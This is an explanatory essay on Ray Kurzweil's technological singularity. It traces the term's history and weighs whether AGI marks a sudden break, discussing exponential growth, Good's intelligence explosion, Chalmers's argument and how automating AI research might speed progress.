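# Ray Kurzweil's singularity and the dispute over AGI as a threshold

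## What singularity, event horizon and AGI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life beyond recognition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. Many writers expect AGI, or something that soon follows it, to bring about the singularity. They treat AGI's arrival as a break that will make earlier AI progress look trivial and whose aftermath nobody can predict. Readers usually credit this picture to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote the best-known books on the subject, although his own version relies on smooth growth. Other writers hold that AI capability rises without large sudden jumps, that AGI is one point in a series, and that people should assess AI as it develops.

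This disagreement is partly about the future and partly about what words mean. Writers borrowed "singularity" and "event horizon" from mathematics and physics but meant different things by them.

### From coal power to superhuman machines

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the usable power from the world's coal output, which he estimated had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower; halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes. Another century at the same rate would multiply power about a thousandfold, and he concluded that an American of the year 2000 would think "in complexities unimaginable to an earlier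 mind". He described the movement from 1200 to 1900 as "unbroken in sequence", but suspected that one more generation of it would force the human mind to "jump". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that by 1909 Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician, who had died the year before, about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. This sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it is Ulam's summary, without quotation marks. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer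 that he wrote the obituary's first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005) nevertheless prints part of the sentence as von Neumann's own words.

In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam and von Neumann probably did not mean anything so exact. Ulam liked mathematical vocabulary, and on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from the same branch of mathematics.

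In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge,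 1993), a fuller account written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". Intelligent computers, or AI, are only one of the four routes to it that the paper lists. The others are large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress carried very far, but for Vinge the essence of the singularity was greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress run into the idea "for the most part independently", which is a reason not to assume that each writer from Adams onwards got it from an earlier one.

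Kurzweil's 2005 book changed the singularity from a point in time to a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines during this period, which he dates to about 2045 based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Superhuman machines are part of his account but no longer define the singularity. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reader on the web forum LessWrong found this concept vaguer than earlier ones.

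### The two images from physics

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a place where the theory's description fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as "a breakdown in spacetime", either in its geometry or in some other basic physical structure. At the centre of an idealised black hole, the equations give an infinite density. Physicists commonly take this as a sign that the theory has reached its limit, and few expect an instrument would measure an infinite value there.

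An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, including light, can escape, so an observer outside receives no signal from anything that happens inside. General relativity describes the horizon without any infinite quantities, and a traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

Speaking of a singularity in history suggests that the rules by which people understand the world will stop working, while speaking of a horizon suggests only that people on this side cannot see the other, where life may be orderly for those who live it. Vinge's *Omni* sentence mixes the two images, since he located the impenetrability at the centre of the black hole, but the horizon blocks the view. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Eden (2016) holds that the term comes from black holes and not from mathematics. That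 fits Vinge well but Ulam badly, since "essential singularity" is a mathematician's phrase.

Kurzweil bases his metaphor on the event horizon. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he points out that no measurable quantity becomes infinite in his account. Even the computing capacity of the whole universe is finite, at about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second by his estimate. He describes a difference in scale instead, asking how brains that perform at most 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation that performs 10<sup>60</sup>, his figure for 2099. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, repeated that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity" but to a horizon, and added that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. One reason he gave was Hawking radiation, a faint glow that theory predicts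 around black holes and that may carry out coded information about the inside. This reason is weak, since nobody has yet detected the glow from a real black hole. He argued more convincingly that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes by reasoning, without entering one.

Vinge made the stronger claim. He chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", according to a remark on record at Elon University.

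A horizon also depends on where the observer stands. Kurzweil wrote that the coming changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", but only from the perspective of people who have not enhanced their own biology. An essay at the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, puts the horizon inside society, where people near the leading edge of technology would still understand the world but those who lag behind would lose sight of them. On that reading, the future may not become opaque to everyone on the same date.

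### Exponential growth and a mathematical singularity

In mathematics, a quantity that grows towards a singularity exceeds every finite limit before a definite date. Exponential growth never does this, however fast it becomes. The AI researcher Walsh (2016) illustrates the difference in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* with the functions 2<sup>t</sup> and 1/(1 − t), where t is time.

| t | 2<sup>t</sup> | 1/(1 − t) |
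|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −0.11 |

The exponential function takes one unit of time for every doubling. The function 1/(1 − t) takes half a unit for its first doubling, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third. These intervals add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. This happens because an exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, while 1/(1 − t) grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, so its growth rate quadruples each time it doubles.

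In the last rows of the table, after t = 1, the formula gives negative numbers, which cannot be amounts of computing power or anything else that people count. If a researcher fits such a curve to real data, the curve must stop matching the data before the date at which it becomes infinite, because some other limit will take effect first.

Walsh observes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and Kurzweil is among them. He wrote that growth rates, though extreme, "will still be finite". He sometimes claims "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Even this kind of growth stays finite at every date. For example, 2 to the power 2<sup>t</sup> has 309 digits at t = 10 and is still finite for every later value of t.

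An exponential curve also has no special date on it. After each doubling time, the curve ahead has the same shape at twice the height. Kurzweil refers to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but the position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn. Stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier year. On a logarithmic scale, as Walsh notes, the same growth is a straight line with no knee. An argument from exponential growth to a break in history therefore needs another premise, for example that something important happens when the curve passes a certain level.

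### AGI and superintelligence

AGI is now the level that writers name most often, but the term is younger than the idea of the singularity. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the concept, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it in 2002. Goertzel needed a book title and wanted to distinguish the field from "narrow" AI, meaning programs that perform only the task engineers trained them for. Ulam, Good and Vinge had all written their texts by then. Later writers have used the new term to explain the old idea, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction now defines the singularity as, especially, the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

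AGI has several competing definitions and no agreed test. Fisher and Severini adopt a loose definition, AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and this report uses the term in a similar sense.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the term, treats human-level AI as a milestone on the way to it. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a superintelligence, and Vinge's singularity also requires greater-than-human ability. Neither man placed the break at AGI itself. Someone who places it there must also believe that superintelligence follows AGI quickly. Vinge did believe this, and called the step from machines as smart as people to smarter ones "only a small leap", but a person can doubt this and accept the rest of his account.

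### Three claims in one word

Eden reduces careful accounts of the singularity to acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. He then uses "discontinuity" for several different claims that need separate names: a sharp break in a graph of intelligence, a turning point in human history, and an inability to foresee what comes afterwards.

A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, well above the earlier trend. An impact jump is a sudden change in the economy, institutions or daily life. A foresight limit is a point beyond which people living earlier cannot make useful predictions. Any one of the three can occur without the other two.

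Suppose the capability jump happens and a company trains a system far better than any before it. The jasmi.news history describes an imagined day like this, when the company declares that it has reached AGI, people argue online about whether the system counts, and the outside world looks much as it did the day before. Firms took decades to make full use of electricity. If they also need years to reorganise their work around the new system, its impact will be gradual, and a forecaster can still predict a good deal about the next few years.

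Kurzweil's own parable illustrates an impact jump without the other kinds of jump. The owner of a lake watches lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water, so he goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they have spread 128-fold, the lake is covered and his fish are dead. The pads grew at the same rate throughout, and anyone who had counted them and knew the doubling time could have predicted the week they would cover the lake. AI's impact could jump in the same way if its price fell steadily until, in a single year, it undercut wages in a large occupation and employers switched together.

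Adams gives an example of a limit on foresight without a sudden jump. He thought few follies had surpassed the attempt of an American of 1800 to educate the American of 1900. Yet the coal series he used to measure the nineteenth century shows only repeated doubling. Small steps added up to a world that people at the start of the century could not have pictured.

Vinge makes all three of these claims. He derives the foresight limit from the capability jump, arguing that people cannot predict the acts of minds much better than their own. Kurzweil's account does not rely on a capability jump. He expects a change that will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves, and he accepts only a partial foresight limit. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden presents as a powerful critic, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because he considers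 the next step no more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity. His argument is about importance, so it does not settle whether AI systems will improve suddenly or whether anyone can foresee the result.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Test scores of successive AI systems are relevant to a capability jump, while figures for employment, output and adoption are relevant to an impact jump. Judging a foresight limit requires comparing recorded forecasts with what happened.

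## Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Ray Kurzweil set out what he calls the law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay, expanded it into *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He starts with the history of technology in general, moves to the falling price of computing, and concludes that machines will think as well as people and later far better. None of these steps depends on a sudden jump in what machines can do.

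Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that most long-range forecasts fail because people judge by recent years and take the current pace of progress to be constant. A short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Steady doubling alone would give about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's figure is higher because he thinks the doubling period is getting shorter.

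### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to people using each generation of tools to make the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by scientists and writers, he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details.

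Kurzweil argues that each technological method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then fast, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Inventors then turn to another method, which begins to improve fast as the old one levels off, and the successive S-curves together form an exponential. In computing he counts five methods: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to stop holding by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

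Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, so he claimed that computing had grown doubly exponentially.

In the essay, Kurzweil expresses the feedback as a small set of equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate rises too, producing a double exponential. The solution he prints for this case has the form (b<sup>ct</sup>)<sup>dt</sup>,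 which equals b<sup>cdt²</sup> and grows more slowly than a double exponential. This looks like an algebra mistake, since his equations do yield a double exponential, as does the formula he fitted to the data. According to that formula, the doubling time fell from about four years in 1900 to about fourteen months in 2000.

Kurzweil has since described the curve differently. Discussing his 2024 book on the American radio programme Science Friday, he called 81 years of computing "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means plain exponential growth, without the upward bend. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the faster growth, because plain exponential growth also passes any given level, only later.

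One objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits have filled a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that technological growth draws on resources that do not run out in the same way, namely the tools that each stage supplies to the next and the variety that inventors and changing markets keep producing. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but puts that limit more than a century away. His answer explains why growth could continue after one method fails, but it does not guarantee that the next method will be ready in time, which depends on the particular technologies.

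### From cheap computing to a thinking machine

Kurzweil connects computing with intelligence by estimating how much calculation a brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. In his 2005 book, he instead scaled up from working models of particular brain regions. Four such estimates fell between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup>, and he adopted the highest to be cautious. His 2001 projection was that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and ten billion brains' worth around 2049.

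The dates are not very sensitive to errors in that multiplication, although neuroscientists can dispute every factor in it. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 100 puts the crossing less than seven years too early, and one that is too low by a factor of 1,000 puts it about ten years too early. This is one of the argument's best features, provided that the doubling continues.

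Kurzweil says that enough hardware does not by itself produce intelligence. For the software, he points to the brain, a physical object that already produces intelligence and that researchers can examine. He expected brain scanners to improve exponentially, and in the 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly he predicted that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He called this analysis something like an "existence proof" that the software was attainable.

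He also argued that the task was smaller than it looked. He estimated that the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression. An adult brain contains vastly more detail than that, so most of it must arise as the brain grows and learns. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the adult brain.

The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design must be, but even a short description can be very hard to find. The existence of brains shows that matter can be arranged to think, but not how many years engineers would need to arrange it. Kurzweil bases his timing on his projections for scanning and computing.

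However, his case does not depend entirely on copying the brain. In the 2006 reply he admitted that brain research had until recently contributed little to AI, and called it only one source of methods. The 2001 essay describes another approach, in which computers learn by reading the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Developers train the leading AI systems of 2026 on enormous quantities of text and other data, which is much closer to this approach than to copying a scanned brain.

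### What he expects in 2029 and in 2045

Kurzweil attaches separate dates to human-level AI and to the singularity, and sixteen years lie between them.

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level in 2029. In РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a Russian news article, he recalls that the date alarmed people and that Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, where the prevailing estimate was that human-level AI was a hundred years away. He sometimes defines this milestone as passing the Turing test, which a machine does if a person conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text hosted by the University of Southern California, quotes a stronger definition, in which an AI can "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass the Turing test and still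 fall well short of this definition.

The stronger version also requires more than AGI as this report defines it. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a software vendor's summary of his interview on the Moonshots podcast, Kurzweil's definition requires expertise across thousands of fields. He expected 2026 to bring "a lot of things that remind us of AGI", without convincing people, and thought everyone would accept its arrival by 2029. Even this milestone, as he pictures it, would follow several years of argument about whether it had been reached.

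In the 2005 book, Kurzweil placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains of 2005 together, and people to have merged with it. He expected machines to have more computing capacity than all living human brains by the early 2030s, but he did not call that the singularity. He describes the merger as gradual. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, on a lecture he gave in 2025, quotes him as expecting molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to computers elsewhere. By 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI", he expects human intelligence to have expanded a millionfold.

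He has kept both dates. Asked about 2045 on Science Friday, he answered "I'm sticking with that prediction" and added that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. The Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 2026) that he still stood by 2029 and 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he mentions no dates but repeats the idea that humans will merge with AI. He says that AI "did not come from Mars" and is a way for people to expand who they are.

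On the Moonshots podcast, Kurzweil said that the next ten years would lead to "my definition of singularity", in which everyone is at least a thousand times more intelligent. This seems to conflict with his date of 2045, but much of the conflict disappears if the growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so a thousandfold increase in the mid-2030s and a millionfold increase in the mid-2040s can lie on the same curve. He has changed the multiple he calls the singularity. Because the curve is smooth, someone has to choose that multiple, and the date of the singularity depends on the choice.

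### The 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly

Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential growth in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil defended his event-horizon metaphor but conceded Kelly's mathematical point that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, writing that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He argued that its consequences become explosive when the growing quantity reaches "transformative levels".

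His example is the growth of the Arpanet, the American research network from which the internet developed. It doubled each year from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million. Both periods contain three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic graph, but the first added 70,000 nodes and the second added 70 million. Ten yearly doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so steady growth over the decade accounts for the whole difference in scale.

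Like his parable of the lily pads, this example shows impact jumping while the growth rate stays steady. It is a little too tidy, since the web and the browser also appeared between the two periods and gave people new reasons to connect. Kurzweil could reply that such inventions sustain exponential growth. Still, an observer in the 1980s could not have predicted from the number of nodes alone what people would use the network for.

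In the reply, Kurzweil also warned against extending the line on a graph with a logarithmic time axis. *The Singularity Is Near* had charted major events in biological and technological evolution with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line. Such a chart measures time backwards from the present, so a falling straight line means that the wait between events shrinks to nothing at the present. Whatever year is chosen as the present, the extended line would put the singularity in that year. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that technologies exist to sustain the growth. By this standard, his evolutionary chart is evidence that change sped up in the past, but it cannot be used to date the singularity.

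Kurzweil comes closer to describing a threshold in two passages of the same reply. In the first, he describes chimpanzees as "just below the threshold" for understanding their own intelligence. He puts the genetic differences that matter between them and humans at a few tens of thousands of bytes, and says this small change had enormous consequences by producing a larger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a thumb suited to handling tools. In the second, he writes that the process of creating intelligence will go into "hyper drive" once people understand human intelligence well enough to reproduce and extend it on ever faster computers. In both passages he treats one level of ability as more important than the levels near it, though he doesn't mention an infinite quantity.

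### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

Kurzweil rejected infinite growth in his choice of equations as well as in his choice of metaphor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, drew attention to an exchange of 2003 between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Some models of self-improving AI make the growth rate of a capability A proportional to a power of A greater than one, which leads to a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil thought another form more plausible:

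dA/dt = kA log A

One way to derive the equation is to let A be the number of AI researchers and suppose that each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A. Their total contribution is then A log A. Ord derived the equation this way and later found that Kurzweil had given the same justification.

If x is log A, the equation becomes dx/dt = kx, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially and A itself grows doubly exponentially. For example, if A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles in each unit of time, A grows to 100, 10,000, 100 million and then 10<sup>16</sup>. Kurzweil preferred growth that stays finite because he did not see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

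Readers nevertheless continue to explain Kurzweil's singularity as an infinite one. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives the name from a mathematical function that breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity", and identifies the function as the rate of progress. Kurzweil is partly responsible for this misreading. In his 2001 essay, he introduced the word using division by numbers ever closer to zero and infinite gravity at the centre of a black hole, and he wrote that progress would appear "to explode into infinity". He added that it would appear this way only from the limited view of present-day people, and that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

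### Why the latest step outweighs all earlier ones

People who expect AGI to be a break often say that it will make all earlier progress in AI look trivial. Exponential growth does have a property that resembles this, and Kurzweil illustrates it with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first four squares hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 grains, and the fifth holds 16. In general, the squares before any given one hold one grain fewer, all together, than that square alone:

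1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−1</sup> = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

Computing power behaves in the same way if it doubles at regular intervals. When it rises from 16 units to 32, the gain of 16 is larger than all the earlier gains combined, and the same is true of every other doubling.

The same engineer could have said this one or two doublings earlier. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them at the middle of the chessboard. The emperor in the story has good reason to start worrying there, because the 33rd square holds about 4.3 billion grains, one more than the whole first half of the board. But every square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, so the halfway point is not mathematically special.

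His comparisons between historical periods repeat the pattern. He wrote that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth saw more than all of the nineteenth. According to TeamDay's summary, he predicted on the Moonshots podcast that the ten years from 2025 would bring as much change as the previous hundred. If he is right about all these periods, people in 1900, 1920 and 2035 could each look back on earlier progress as slight, but only those in 2035 would have lived to see AGI.

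Under doubly exponential growth, all earlier growth becomes small even faster relative to each new step, but there is still no single step at which it becomes trivial. In the example that starts from 10, the rise to 100 is 9 times as large as everything before it, the rise to 10,000 is 99 times as large, and the rise to 100 million is 9,999 times as large.

Whether past growth looks small also depends on how people measure it. In absolute amounts, the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, but as multiples, all doublings are equal. The early doublings were also as necessary as the late ones, since nobody can reach the 33rd square of the chessboard without filling the first 32. Kurzweil uses logarithmic graphs, which show multiples, to show that growth has been regular, and absolute amounts to explain why it feels sudden. РИА Новости quotes him contrasting the sequence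 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 2, 4, 8, and saying that when something develops so fast, progress seems to begin all at once.

Singling out AGI therefore requires a premise about AGI itself, such as that it can replace human researchers or that its effects on society begin at that level. The doubling arithmetic doesn't support either premise.

### How much of the threshold view is Kurzweil's

Several parts of the threshold view do appear in his work. He expects a change so rapid that it will seem a rupture in human history. He also thinks that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence will "necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy learned skills to one another in seconds, work much faster than neurons and remember perfectly. This claim and the remark about hyper drive make human-level AI more important in his account than an ordinary point on a graph.

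Kurzweil disagrees with the threshold view about both the break itself and what follows it. In his reply to Kelly, he agrees that the singularity "is not a discrete event", and his timetable places it sixteen years after human-level AI. He also thinks people can reason about the future beyond it. When he finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. By 2001, after twenty years of thinking about it, he believed one could say a good deal about life afterward. He expects people to merge with the machines as the change happens, rather than watch it from outside.

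Kurzweil's position contains an unresolved tension. In his 2001 model, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, by the same rule before and after machines reach human level. If human-level machines sharply accelerated research, as some of his statements suggest, growth should rise above the old curve soon after 2029, and a date of 2045 read off that curve would be too late. If the curve already accounts for everything that better machines contribute to research, 2045 can stand, but human-level AI then causes no change of pace. Kurzweil's dates fit this second possibility, while Good and Vinge chose the first and attributed the explosion to the machines' ability to design their successors. A writer who presents AGI as a sudden break can therefore cite some of Kurzweil's statements about human-level machines, but has to take the argument for the break from Good or Vinge.

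## The argument that AGI is a break with everything before it

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the classic argument for a break into a few lines of a long paper about memory, meaning and the brain. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
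3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Some of these would be better than the machine itself, and could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends on step 4, which Good did not spell out. His definition guarantees that the machine is better than people at design, but not that it can improve on itself, since the next improvement may be too hard even for it. Repeated improvements also need not add up to an explosion. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the design problems get harder, and Good offered no evidence about that when he wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

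I. J. Good recommended building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument starts from a machine far more intelligent than people, not from AGI. He addressed the step from AGI to such a machine in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can make human brains by having children. Good thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine with human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though the factor of two was a guess. If he was right, and the price of computing kept halving every few years, ultraintelligence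 would follow human-level AI after a single halving.

### From human level to far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers made that missing step explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began from Good's argument and divided it into stages. He used AI+ for any AI with greater than human intelligence and AI++ for a vastly more intelligent one, as *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) explains. With plain "AI" meaning human-level AI, the argument is:

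1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, unless certain defeating conditions obtain.

The philosopher Prinz (2013) finds the reasoning problematic but summarises the support for its early steps. The brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and whatever method produces human-level AI will produce something better if people extend it. The step from AI to AI+ therefore depends on the method being extendible, which Chalmers defines as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). Chalmers pointed out that biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, does not obviously qualify, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

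A faithful copy of a human brain might not be extendible either, except that engineers could run it faster. Neural network training looks more extendible, because developers have repeatedly built better systems by using more computing power, more data and better techniques. A system that learns only by imitating human writing might level off near human ability, but developers can also train systems in other ways. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it plays both games far better than the engineers who built it.

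The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that this kind of success carries over to science. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he points out that AlphaZero improved within a fixed framework that people designed. A game also supplies a score to improve. He asks what score a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, and leaves those who predict an explosion to explain how optimisation would produce new concepts. His challenge applies to the step from AI+ to AI++ if further progress needs new concepts, but is weaker if more of the same engineering is enough.

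Prinz's most serious objection is that human life may end long before any singularity. Extinction would stop the process without refuting the argument, since Chalmers allowed for defeating conditions.

Chalmers's version is more cautious than Good's and gives less support to a sudden break. According to an online summary, also called *The Singularity*, he suggests that "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Someone can accept every step and still expect thirty years between AGI and AI+, and another thirty before AI++, but AGI itself is the break only if those later steps are fast. Kurzweil's gap of sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity is within Chalmers's limits.

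### Why skill at AI research could be a special point

People who expect rapid change usually argue that AI research is itself a job for intelligent workers. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a company has trained an AI system to do the same work, it can run copies day and night, as many and as fast as its computers allow. If those copies find ways to make the system better or cheaper to run, the company has more and better researchers for the next round.

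This reasoning also explains why partial automation could have modest effects and full automation large ones. If AI takes over only some of the steps in a project that must be done in order, the project still has to wait for people to finish the others, however fast the machines are. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to machines that work 10 times and 1,000 times as fast as people.

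| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up with machines 10 times as fast | Speed-up with machines 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, a laboratory that has handed over nine tenths of its work to machines runs about ten times as fast, and handing over the last tenth makes it a hundred times faster again. Someone who predicted the effect of full automation from the gains of partial automation would badly underestimate it. In the middle column, handing over the last tenth less than doubles the speed. The human bottleneck therefore matters most when machines are much faster than the people they replace. That comparison has to include the time machines spend waiting, such as the two months a training run may occupy a data centre, whether a person or a machine planned it.

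The delays differ between parts of the industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. According to the paper, the software loop would probably become automatic first and have the shortest delays, because each pass requires only training new models. Chip production would probably come last, since each pass requires new factories. Human labour could thus stop limiting software research years before it stops limiting chip supply.

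Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than proportionally. In an email debate on a futurist mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave the example of human-equivalent computers that take two years to double computer speeds, then one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that doubling their number next year was unlikely to halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example only as an introduction to positive feedback. Hanson's point is a serious objection to the argument from copying, but a weaker one if the machines are also better researchers.

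Some critics deny that human-level AI is a threshold. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the singularity posted on LessWrong, argued that people have designed computers with the help of computers for decades, and that the machines' share of the work is gradually growing. The commenter thought this would produce a different growth curve from one in which computers reach human level and suddenly take off. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan likewise doubted that engineers could build the chips of the time without the help of earlier ones. Good himself expected people working closely with machines to produce the best intellectual work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

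These critics are right that human ability has no special place on a general scale of intelligence. It matters for research because people currently do the parts that machines cannot, and their limits slow the rest. But this only partly supports the claim that AGI is a break, because machines will probably take over different parts at different times, so AI's share of the work will rise through 90 and 99 percent before it reaches 100. If automating the last tenth takes a decade, even a thousandfold acceleration in research will build up over years.

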